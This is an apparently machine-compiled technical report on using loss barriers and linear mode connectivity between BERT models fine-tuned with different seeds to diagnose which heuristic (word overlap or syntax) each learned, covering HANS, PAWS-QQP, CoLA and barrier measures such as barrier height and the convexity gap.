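# Loss barriers between fine-tuned language models as a sign of which heuristic each has learned

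## What a loss barrier is and why it might reveal a heuristic

A loss barrier is a rise in error along the straight line between the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of two trained neural networks with the same design. One way to look for a barrier is to average the two sets of weights and test the resulting network. It sometimes does about as well as the two originals, which suggests that there is no barrier between them, but it can also do far worse, which shows that there is one.

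Researchers first used loss barriers to study the training process. More recently, they have used them to distinguish models that look equally good but have learned different heuristics. A heuristic here is a shallow rule that usually gives the right label on the training data but fails on other inputs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions a vision network that recognizes monkeys well but may label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures appeared with people.

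Using loss barriers to diagnose which heuristic a model has learned goes back to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), by Juneja, Bansal and colleagues. They fine-tuned copies of one language model on the same examples. The resulting models scored about the same on the usual test but handled unusual sentences differently.

### Fine-tuning and the random seed

The language model was BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, used about 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from books and English Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals. It also trained the network to judge whether one passage followed another in the source.

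Fine-tuning, the second stage, trains the model further on a labeled task, such as sorting sentence pairs into classes. It adds one layer, the classifier head, which turns the network's internal summary of the input into a score for each label. The head starts from random weights because pretraining produced none for it. Fine-tuning then adjusts every weight, old and new, and the smaller version of BERT has about 110 million of them. This takes a few hours at most on one graphics processor, so anyone with a pretrained model can easily make many fine-tuned ones.

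Two fine-tuning runs on the same data rarely end with the same weights. Each run's random seed determines the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the seed between runs.

### The loss surface, seen along one line

The loss measures how badly a network does on a set of labeled examples. It is low when the network gives high probability to the right labels, and training lowers it by changing the weights in small steps. We can picture a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training ends somewhere low. The landscape has as many horizontal directions as the network has weights, so nobody can draw all of it, but a slice through it is easy to draw.

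Linear interpolation gives such a slice. It blends model A and model B weight by weight. A weight that is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B becomes 0.4 in the half-and-half blend, and 0.3 in the blend that is three quarters A. No training happens along the way. Each blend is simply a new network, and one runs it on test examples to read off its loss. The curve can take either of these shapes:

```
  Barrier                        No barrier

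  loss                           loss
   |        ______                |
   |       /      \               |
   |      /        \              |
   |  A__/          \__B          |  A__            __B
   |                              |     \__________/
   +----------------------        +----------------------
    all A    half    all B         all A    half    all B
```

If A and B on the left each have a loss of 0.4 and the worst blend has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.5 high. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) measures the height from the average of A's and B's losses; other definitions use a slightly different baseline when those losses differ. Two models with a barrier near zero are linearly connected, and a basin here means a region of weight space whose models are linearly connected to one another.

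A blend of two good networks may not work, because each layer operates on the output of the layer before it, and a layer halfway between two good settings may fit neither network. A barrier can also arise merely from the order of the neurons. As Crisostomi explains, reordering the neurons inside a network leaves its outputs unchanged, but two networks that compute the same function with their neurons in different orders can give a useless average. A barrier alone therefore doesn't prove that two models behave differently.

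The test can distinguish between models only if the line connecting them is straight. Earlier experiments had found that a curved path of low loss joins practically any two trained solutions, so if curved paths counted, nearly all good models would share one basin. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) therefore defines a basin as a region where most straight-line blends of models have a similarly low loss.

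### One task and two rules

The main test case is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, the usual training corpus, which has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. MNLI labels a pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, and "contradiction" or "neutral" otherwise. Here, both of the latter count as "non-entailment".

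Juneja and colleagues illustrate the task with the premise "The dog scared the cat." A model could judge hypotheses about it by word overlap, answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, or by syntax, working out who scared whom.

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Label under the word-overlap rule | Label under the syntactic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat was scared by the dog. | entailment | entailment | entailment |
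| The dog was scared by the cat. | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment |

Only the second hypothesis separates the two rules. (The overlap covers just the content words, "dog", "cat" and "scared", since "was" and "by" do not occur in the premise. A stricter case is the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which adds no new word at all and is still false.)

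MNLI contains few examples that would discourage a model from relying on word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 training pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The rule is therefore right about nine times in ten when it applies, and the contradicting pairs make up less than 0.1% of the training set. Even those pairs may not help much, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

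An ordinary test set has the same weakness, because it comes from the same source as the training data. Success on such examples is called in-distribution generalization, and success on examples from a different source is called out-of-distribution generalization. The 100 BERT runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the in-distribution test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on out-of-distribution pairs that only swap subject and object. Without examining the loss surface, the researchers conjectured that it probably has many low points that attract the network equally, and that the seed determines more or less arbitrarily which one a run reaches.

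### The expectation before 2022

Work on image classifiers suggested a single basin instead. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when in training a network's final basin is settled. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order of examples and random alterations of the images. Then they interpolated between the two trained networks.

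When the copies separated at the very start, every network except the smallest showed a barrier, and the error of the blends rose to the level of random guessing. Copies that separated late enough were linearly connected. The split had to come about 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small image network, and about 20% for the larger ResNet-50, which was trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Frankle and colleagues also tested whether late copies were connected only because they had less time to drift apart. They gave copies of two of the smaller networks a full-length training after the split, and the barriers did not change.

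Fine-tuning looks like an extreme case of a late split, since sibling runs share all of pretraining, so one would expect no barrier between them. Neyshabur and colleagues took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, photographs, quick sketches and other images. Two runs from the same pretrained weights generally had no barrier between them, and some blends did slightly better than either run. Runs trained from scratch had a clear barrier, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned siblings also made similar mistakes, and their weights were much closer together. On photographs, the distance between them was 193, compared with 815 for networks trained from scratch. The study covered only images, and the researchers warned that transfer learning for text differs in character.

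Juneja and colleagues then tested text classifiers and found large barriers between some BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The models fell into groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between groups. On MNLI, one group relied on word overlap, while the other was sensitive to syntax.

Later results have qualified the older view without overturning it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly disturbed one of two identical networks and trained both on the same sequence of data, so any barrier at the end had to come from the disturbance. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, but more pretraining did not always add stability. On two language tasks, the BERT models with the longest pretraining had the largest barriers, and in OLMo, a newer language model that generates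 text, longer pretraining could also make fine-tuning less stable. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists a shared early phase of training as one of two settings in which linear connection is common. The other is reordering neurons to make two networks match.

### Why a barrier might point to a heuristic

Intuitively, a blend of two networks works if both do their job in roughly the same way. If one network's later layers depend on which words occur and the other's on how the words fit together, the halfway network may carry out neither computation properly. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) conjectures that two models that both minimize the loss must rely on different mechanisms if they cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered neurons. A curved path of low loss is much weaker evidence that two models share a mechanism, because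 the same paper reports simple curved paths of low loss between models with different mechanisms, where the loss did not stay low along the straight path.

Under the conjecture, two linearly connected models can still differ in some of their answers, and Kwok and colleagues found differences in the internal representations of networks with no barrier between them. A barrier is therefore better evidence that two models differ than its absence is that they are the same.

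If the conjecture holds even approximately, loss barriers could help find heuristics that current tests miss. The 100 BERT runs show that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal which heuristic a model uses. The standard remedy is a diagnostic set, a collection of test examples built so that a model following a given heuristic gets them wrong, but someone has to think of the heuristic first. HANS, the diagnostic set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built for natural language inference, targets three heuristics chosen in advance, so a model that relies on a fourth could pass it. Measuring a barrier requires only the models and ordinary labeled examples. If a barrier separated one group of models from the rest, that would be a reason to look for a difference nobody had suspected. Finding out what the difference is would still take behavioral tests, because the height of a barrier doesn't identify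 it.

### Behavioral commitment

A diagnosis of which heuristic a model has learned is more useful if it still holds after further training. In this report, "behavioral commitment" means that a fine-tuning run follows one rule and that further training will not change which rule it follows. Either condition can fail without the other. A run might consistently apply word overlap now but abandon it after another pass through the data, or it might settle permanently into a mixture of rules.

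*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports experiments with training sentences that favored either a rule about sentence structure or a rule about word order, in varying proportions. Every run whose out-of-distribution behavior became stable ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy, which means that it applied one rule throughout. When the training data was mixed, the random seed determined which rule that was. Mixed data also produced more runs that never became stable, so whether a model has committed to one rule needs to be checked for each run.

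The second part is harder to support, and some of the evidence concerns weights rather than behavior. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) examines why image classifiers stay where they are even when a curved path of low loss leads to another solution. The loss stayed nearly flat along such paths, but the valley narrowed toward the middle, so small sideways steps raised the loss more there. The noise in training tends to push a model out of narrow places into wide ones. When the researchers placed a model partway along a path and let it move only along that path, training drove it back to the nearest end, in places even against a slight rise in loss. Smaller batches and larger learning rates, which both make training noisier, sped up the return.

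This makes it plausible that a run stays in its basin, which is a region of weights. The run's rule, which is a pattern of answers, could still change within that region unless the models there share a heuristic. Whether they do has to be measured, starting with a collection of fine-tuned models and a test of what each one does.

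## Collecting fine-tuned models and measuring which heuristic each one uses

The diagnosis starts with many models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Any difference in how two of these models treat a sentence must therefore come from the seed. Each model is then tested on an in-distribution set, where the models should perform similarly, and on a diagnostic set, where they may differ.

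### One hundred BERT models

For MNLI, Juneja and colleagues reused the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned in 2019 and made public. Each fine-tuning run went through the training data three times.

The in-distribution test was MNLI's development set of 9,815 sentence pairs, which no run had trained on. All 100 runs scored about 84%, within 1.2 points of one another, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526, so the choice of run did not affect accuracy on 72% of the set. Some of the 526 pairs have doubtful labels. In others, a false hypothesis reuses nearly all of the premise's words, and errors on these pairs are consistent with relying on word overlap.

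Even the spread of 1.2 points may be mostly noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, fine-tuned this size of BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase task. The best 15% of the runs on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on another set from the same source. Jordan also derives that a finite test set by itself produces a variance of at least the error rate divided by the product of the number of examples and the number of classes. (This assumes that the training method is well calibrated, so that when 30% of runs choose a label, that label is right about 30% of the time.) For MNLI, the minimum is 0.16 / (9,815 × 3), or a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. One hundred equally good runs would then range over a little more than one point, as these did. There could still be a small real difference between groups of runs within that range.

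Starting every run from the same pretrained model limits how far the results generalize. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports on copies of BERT pretrained from different seeds, each fine-tuned five times. On HANS pairs whose correct label is non-entailment, runs from the same pretrained copy agreed 88.3% of the time, while runs from different copies agreed 81.9% of the time. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes a larger effect in 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Their pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. The share of runs that rely on word overlap may therefore differ from one pretrained BERT to the next. The barrier test still needs a common starting point, because separately trained networks usually have barriers between them regardless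 of which heuristics they use.

### How HANS is built

McCoy was also the lead author of the HANS paper, which came out earlier in 2019. The three heuristics it targets all lead a model to answer "entailment" too readily. The table shows an example where each heuristic fails, with the accuracy of the 100 BERT runs on both halves of the set. The heuristics give the right label in the entailed half and the wrong one in the non-entailed half.

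| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" when the hypothesis is | Pair on which it fails | Entailed half, lowest to highest run | Non-entailed half, lowest to highest run (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 93–98% | 5–55% (28%) |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 98–100% | 1–14% (5%) |
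| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 96–100% | 3–24% (13%) |

The heuristics are nested, since every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence consists of words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues therefore left out of each category any pair that a narrower heuristic covers. They wrote ten sentence templates per heuristic, five for each half, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose vocabulary that keeps every sentence plausible, so a model can't reject a hypothesis merely because it describes something odd, such as a book reading a student.

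MNLI has three labels, but HANS has only two because its creators merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment". They often couldn't tell which of the two applied. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor didn't help the judge, but doesn't rule it out. To score an MNLI model on HANS, one takes the label with the highest probability and counts both "contradiction" and "neutral" as non-entailment. A model that gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction is therefore scored as answering "entailment". Adding the last two probabilities would change the answer to "non-entailment", but McCoy and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered, because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label.

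The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers labeled 76% of a sample correctly, and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the heuristics don't explain their mistakes.

### Reading a score below 50%

With two labels, a model that guessed would get about half of the non-entailed pairs right. If it guessed evenly among MNLI's three labels, it would get about two thirds right, since two of the three count as non-entailment. There are 5,000 non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs (HANS-LO), so chance would change a guesser's score by less than a point. The BERT run that scored 5% wrongly answered "entailment" on the other 95% of these pairs, so it wasn't guessing. It also can't have been answering "entailment" to everything, because it would then have failed most of MNLI.

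The runs' HANS-LO scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. If each run made its mistakes on unrelated pairs, the mistakes would average out over thousands of pairs and the runs would score almost alike. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) attributes most of the variance on sets of this kind to correlated predictions, meaning that a run that gets one pair wrong tends to get related pairs wrong too.

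A score near 50% is harder to read, because it can combine very different results on different constructions. Accuracy on HANS-LO breaks down as follows:

| Construction | Example | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
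| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Every run failed on passives, so passives can't distinguish one run from another. No run mastered any construction, and the best overall score was only 55%. In this literature, a "syntax-aware" BERT model is one that uses sentence structure more than the other runs do, and it still makes many mistakes.

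The 100 runs show that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI sometimes learns, at least in part, to tell who did what to whom. A single run can miss this. The HANS paper tested one fine-tuned BERT model, which scored 0% on the swapped pairs.

### Diagnostic sets for paraphrase and grammaticality

Juneja and colleagues repeated the diagnosis on two other tasks. One is paraphrase detection with Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a corpus of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, each labeled as duplicate or not. About 1,000 pairs use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model can label most of these pairs correctly without using word order.

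Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, a set of question pairs in which word order matters. Their program tagged each word or phrase in a real question by type, swapped items of the same type, and used a language model to keep only fluent results. It turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Annotators corrected the grammar, five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. The part made from QQP questions is called PAWS-QQP. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its PAWS-QQP score to 85%, so BERT could learn the distinction but had not learned it from QQP.

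PAWS-QQP scores are on a different scale from HANS-LO scores because 31.3% of the PAWS-QQP pairs really are paraphrases. A model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about 31% rather than zero, and BERT's 33.5% is barely above that. The test portion is also small, at 677 pairs, so a gap of one percentage point between two runs is about seven pairs.

The other task is to judge whether an English sentence is acceptable. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA, a collection of 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications, labeled with the original authors' verdicts. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is labeled acceptable and "Betsy buttered at the toast" unacceptable. The in-domain test sentences come from the same 17 publications as the training data. The out-of-domain sentences, 516 for development and 533 for testing,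 come from six others, including works on passives and relative clauses. A model that has memorized the topics of the 17 publications should do worse on the other six.

About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a model could reach about that accuracy by labeling every sentence acceptable. Warstadt and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation, which measures how closely the model's yes-or-no answers track the correct ones. It runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 when the model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones. Five linguistics students, tested on 200 sentences, had an average correlation of 0.70.

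CoLA's out-of-domain part is less useful than HANS for identifying a model's heuristic, because it wasn't built around a particular one. A low score shows that a model's knowledge of grammar did not transfer, but it doesn't suggest what rule the model followed. Juneja and colleagues made 48 CoLA runs with a different training program, in which apparently only the order of the examples varied. They chose that program because it gave larger barriers, so the CoLA runs can't show how common barriers are under ordinary settings.

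### Which score to compare

The simplest measure of reliance on word overlap is accuracy on HANS-LO, where a high score means little reliance. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, instead define a HEUR score as accuracy on examples that agree with the heuristic minus accuracy on examples that contradict it. A model that always follows word overlap scores 100, and one that ignores it should score near zero.

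Their results show why one needs both halves as well as the difference:

| Model | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | HEUR score | Average of the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, after one pass through the data | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 | 50.5% |
| BERT-base, after six passes | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 | 52.8% |
| RoBERTa-base, after six passes | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 | 87.4% |

Between one pass and six, BERT's accuracy rose by 40 points on the non-entailed half and fell by 35 on the entailed half. These changes came mostly from answering "entailment" less often rather than from learning syntax, and the model could barely tell the two kinds of pair apart at either stage. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, ended with nearly the same HEUR score but got most of both halves right.

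This problem is smaller among the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues, where accuracy varied by 50 points on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs but only 5 on the entailed ones. Some of the variation probably reflects a general readiness to say "entailment", since Juneja and colleagues found that runs with higher accuracy on one half tended to have lower accuracy on the other. HANS-LO accuracy alone is still a reasonable way to rank those models, but in a new population, one should check both halves before relying on it.

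A single HANS total would be a poor substitute for the HANS-LO score. HANS-LO makes up one sixth of the pairs, so a 50-point gap on it shrinks to about 8 points in the total. Scoring the three heuristics separately is also useful, because their nesting does not predict how models behave. A model that always applied the lexical-overlap rule would fail on all three, yet the BERT runs did better on constituent pairs (13% on average) than on subsequence pairs (5%), even though the constituent rule is narrower. McCoy and colleagues saw the same pattern in their single BERT model. They suggest that the subsequence sentences may be harder, or that a model can learn a broad rule along with exceptions to it.

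### How many runs to collect

The number of runs needed depends on how rare the less common heuristic is. If a share *p* of all runs follow it, the chance that *n* independent runs include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Juneja and colleagues' results suggest trying *p* = 0.12, because 12 of their 100 MNLI runs fell into the smaller cluster, and *p* ≈ 0.02, because 1 of their 48 CoLA runs was separate from the rest.

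| Number of runs | Chance of missing a rule that 12% of runs follow | Chance of missing a rule that 1 run in 48 follows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 94% |
| 5 | 53% | 90% |
| 10 | 28% | 81% |
| 24 | 5% | 60% |
| 100 | practically zero | 12% |

A 95% chance of seeing the rarer rule at least once takes about 24 runs in the first case and about 142 in the second. Testing whether models with the rarer rule are connected to each other requires at least two such models, and a 95% chance of getting them takes 38 runs when the rule's share is 12%.

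These shares are estimates. Twelve in 100 is compatible with a true share from about 7% to 20%, and at 7%, 42 runs would be needed instead of 24. One in 48 is compatible with a true share from well under 1% to about 11%, so the figure of 142 is only a rough guide.

Many studies use far fewer runs. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned each model six times, varying both the learning rate and the seed, and reported the median, which would hide a rule that only one of the six runs followed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in large language models, uses three seeds and notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning such models is expensive. Fine-tuning BERT takes a modest amount of compute. The 100 QQP runs took about 500 hours on one graphics processor, and the 48 CoLA runs took about 10 hours.

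### What a diagnostic set cannot show

A low score on HANS-LO shows that a model answers as the word-overlap rule would, but not that it uses that rule, because any other rule that gives the same answers on the same pairs would produce the same score. McCoy and colleagues called the behavior of their models only "consistent with" the heuristics.

A low score doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of syntax. Before fine-tuning, the BERT model tested on HANS does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to identify the subject. McCoy and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning removed this ability, and conclude that the MNLI examples didn't make clear how to apply it to inference. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, raise the same difficulty about tests in which large language models had to rearrange sentences.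 A wrong answer could come from a model that represents a sentence's structure but prefers a superficial cue, or from one that never represented the structure at all.

High scores can also mislead. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data but withheld some constructions. They included passive premises with false hypotheses but none with true ones. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises with true hypotheses, probably because it had learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. On a test where every passive premise had a false hypothesis, that shortcut would have scored well and could have been mistaken for an understanding of grammar. HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models may also have been pretrained on it. Mueller and colleagues could not rule this out for their own test sentences because the developers of several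 models they tested had not disclosed the training data.

Finally, a test set can separate fine-tuned models fairly well even when the heuristic it was built to test is not how they differ. Juneja and colleagues suspect this is true of PAWS-QQP, because the barriers between their QQP models correlated more closely with performance on ordinary QQP questions than with performance on the scrambled ones. They conclude that sensitivity to scrambled words may not be what separates those models.

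## Measuring the barrier between two models

Once every model has a score on the diagnostic set, the next step is to measure the barrier between each pair of models. This step does not use the diagnostic set.

### The procedure

Juneja and colleagues measured each pair of models, A and B, as follows:

1. Draw 512 labeled examples at random, and use the same sample for every mixture of the pair.
2. Mix the weights, with a share α from A and 1 − α from B, for α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The two ends of this grid are B and A themselves, so each pair requires nine new networks.
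3. Run all 11 networks on the sample and record the average loss of each.
4. Reduce the 11 losses to a single number for the size of the barrier.

A toy network in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) makes it easy to see how a mixture of two perfect networks can fail. It has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is (1 − w₁w₂)², so it is perfect whenever the weights multiply to 1. Suppose A has the weights 2 and 0.5, and B has 0.5 and 2. The half-and-half mixture then has the weights 1.25 and 1.25, which multiply to about 1.56, and its loss is about 0.32. (A and B compute the same function, so this particular barrier comes only from the arrangement of the weights.)

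### Barrier height

Step 4 allows several definitions. The most common one comes from Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. If L(X) is the loss of network X, the barrier height is

```
BH(A, B) = max over α of { L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)] },   0 ≤ α ≤ 1
```

The part in square brackets is the baseline, the loss a mixture would have if the loss changed at a steady rate from B to A. BH is the largest rise above that baseline. It can't be negative, because the loss equals the baseline at α = 0 and α = 1.

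Frankle and colleagues had used the average of the two endpoint losses as the baseline for every mixture. This definition agrees with BH when both models have the same loss. If A has a loss of 0.50 and B has a loss of 0.40, and the loss changes linearly between them, the older definition gives a barrier of 0.05, the difference between A's loss and the average. BH is zero in this case, which is why Entezari and colleagues preferred it. Later papers use both definitions, so comparing published barriers requires checking which baseline each paper used.

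A BH of zero does not guarantee a good mixture. If A has a loss of 0.40, B has a loss of 2.00, and the halfway mixture has a loss of 1.20, there is no barrier, but the mixture is poor. A BH of zero also means little if A and B are almost the same network, as *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) points out.

### The convexity gap

BH can also miss a hump in the loss curve between fine-tuned models. Mixtures of such models often have a lower loss than either endpoint, so a hump in the middle can stay below the baseline. Juneja and colleagues saw these lower losses on MNLI, especially between models that did well on HANS-LO. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* reports the same for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, after fine-tuning on a few examples per class. On the dataset with the largest gain, the mixtures' test loss was about 0.12 lower on average than the better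 endpoint's.

Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

```
CG(A, B) = max over γ and β of BH( γA + (1 − γ)B,  βA + (1 − β)B ),   0 ≤ γ, β ≤ 1
```

The proportions γ and β mark the two ends of the segment being examined. CG is never smaller than BH because the whole line (γ = 1, β = 0) is one of the segments over which CG takes the maximum.

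Computing CG requires no extra networks. For each of the 165 triples of the 11 grid points, one draws a straight line between the losses of the outer two points and measures how far the loss of the middle point rises above it. CG is the largest such rise, or zero if there is none.

The following losses are invented to show how the two measures can disagree:

| α | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (model B) | 0.50 |
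| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 1 (model A) | 0.50 |

Both endpoints have a loss of 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50 everywhere. No mixture has a higher loss, so BH is 0. Between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7, however, the loss is 0.38 at both ends and 0.46 in the middle, a rise of 0.08. No other part of the line has a larger rise, so CG is 0.08.

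Under BH, these models count as linearly connected and in the same basin, whereas under CG each lies on the outer slope of its own dip, with a ridge between the two dips. CG is the better measure for what Juneja and colleagues wanted to know, which was whether two models can reach the same low point along straight lines on which the loss never rises. From B, the loss falls as far as α = 0.3, but it has to rise again before reaching the other dip. BH is more relevant for deciding whether averaging the two models is safe, since every mixture here is at least as good as the originals.

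Curves of this shape do occur. In Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, some mixtures had a lower loss than both endpoints, but the curve still had a hump, where accuracy dropped. The researchers therefore measured the hump from the average of the low points on either side. In the invented example, this also gives 0.08.

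Juneja and colleagues also tried a third measure, the area under the loss curve after subtracting the lowest loss on the line from every point. For the invented pair, this is about 0.044. The area is hard to interpret because it can be large even when there is no hump. If the loss falls steadily from 0.50 at one model to 0.40 at the other, the area is 0.05, which is larger than the invented pair's, even though BH and CG are both zero.

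### From pairs of models to a basin

CG describes two models at a time, whereas a basin is a region that may hold dozens. To connect the two, Juneja and colleagues defined an ε-convex basin, where ε is a tolerance of zero or more. It is a convex set of weight settings, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For any points w₁ to wₙ in the set, and any proportions α₁ to αₙ that are not negative and add up to 1, the loss must satisfy

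```
L(α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ)  ≤  ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + αₙL(wₙ)
```

A region is a basin if no mixture of any number of its points has a loss more than ε above the weighted average of those points' losses. With ε = 0, the loss over the region is convex, like a bowl. A group of trained models forms a basin if this condition holds throughout the region made up of all their mixtures.

Inside an ε-convex basin, CG is at most ε for every pair of models. Applied to two points, the ε-convexity condition bounds the quantity that barrier height (BH) maximizes, so the BH between them is at most ε. Because the basin is convex, it contains the whole line segment between any two of its models, and the same bound holds for the BH on every part of that segment. CG is the largest of these heights, so it is also at most ε.

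The converse is false. If three models each have a loss of 0.40, and the loss stays at 0.40 along all three lines between them, every CG is zero. But an equal mixture of the three models is not on any of those lines, so it could have a loss of 0.60. The models would then form an ε-convex basin only if ε were at least 0.20.

Juneja and colleagues found signs of this in BERT by mapping the MNLI validation loss across several planes through weight space, each determined by three models. When the three models came from both ends of the HANS-LO ranking, a large area of high loss filled the middle of the plane and cut into the edges between unlike models. When all three came from the same end, the loss still rose in the middle, but less. For the models that did well on HANS-LO, this rise was smallest along the perimeter. Low barriers between all pairs are therefore necessary but not sufficient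 for a basin in the strict sense, and groups based on pairwise CG only approximate such basins.

Two models can also have a clear barrier between them even when each is almost connected to a third. In *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier to have low loss along the lines to 50 others, after reordering their neurons to match. Its average barrier to five further networks was 0.078, compared with 0.383 between two ordinary networks. Showing that ten models share a basin therefore requires measuring all 45 pairs, not just nine pairs that link them together.

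One can test the interior of a group directly by evaluating random mixtures of many models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) does this with copies of a network that separate during training. When the copies separated late enough, random mixtures had a lower training loss than the endpoints did on average, while random disturbances of the endpoints almost always made them worse. The low-loss region in these networks, which were image classifiers and a regression model, extended through the interior as well as along the lines between endpoints. The planes through BERT models suggest that the same may not hold for text classifiers.

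### Training loss, validation loss or accuracy

Entezari and colleagues measured barriers in the training loss. Juneja and colleagues used the validation loss for their main results, but repeated the MNLI analysis with the training loss and again found a strong relation between CG and HANS-LO accuracy. An advantage of the training loss is that it requires no held-out examples.

The training loss can also reveal barriers that don't appear in the test loss. Hepburn and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the networks overfitted badly. For pairs that started from different random weights, the training loss had a barrier and training accuracy fell by about 80% along the line between the two networks, but the test loss only flattened out there. The researchers think this is probably because mixing the networks partly undoes the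 overfitting, which lowers the test loss and offsets the rise. BERT runs with only three passes through the data may overfit less, but measuring both losses for a few pairs is a useful precaution that takes little compute.

Some studies measure accuracy instead of loss. According to *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024), one advantage of accuracy is that its barrier can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, whereas a loss barrier has no upper limit. But accuracy is less sensitive, because it changes only when the most probable label changes. If a mixture lowered the probability of the correct label from 90% to 60% on every example, the loss would rise from 0.11 to 0.51 and accuracy would stay at 100%.

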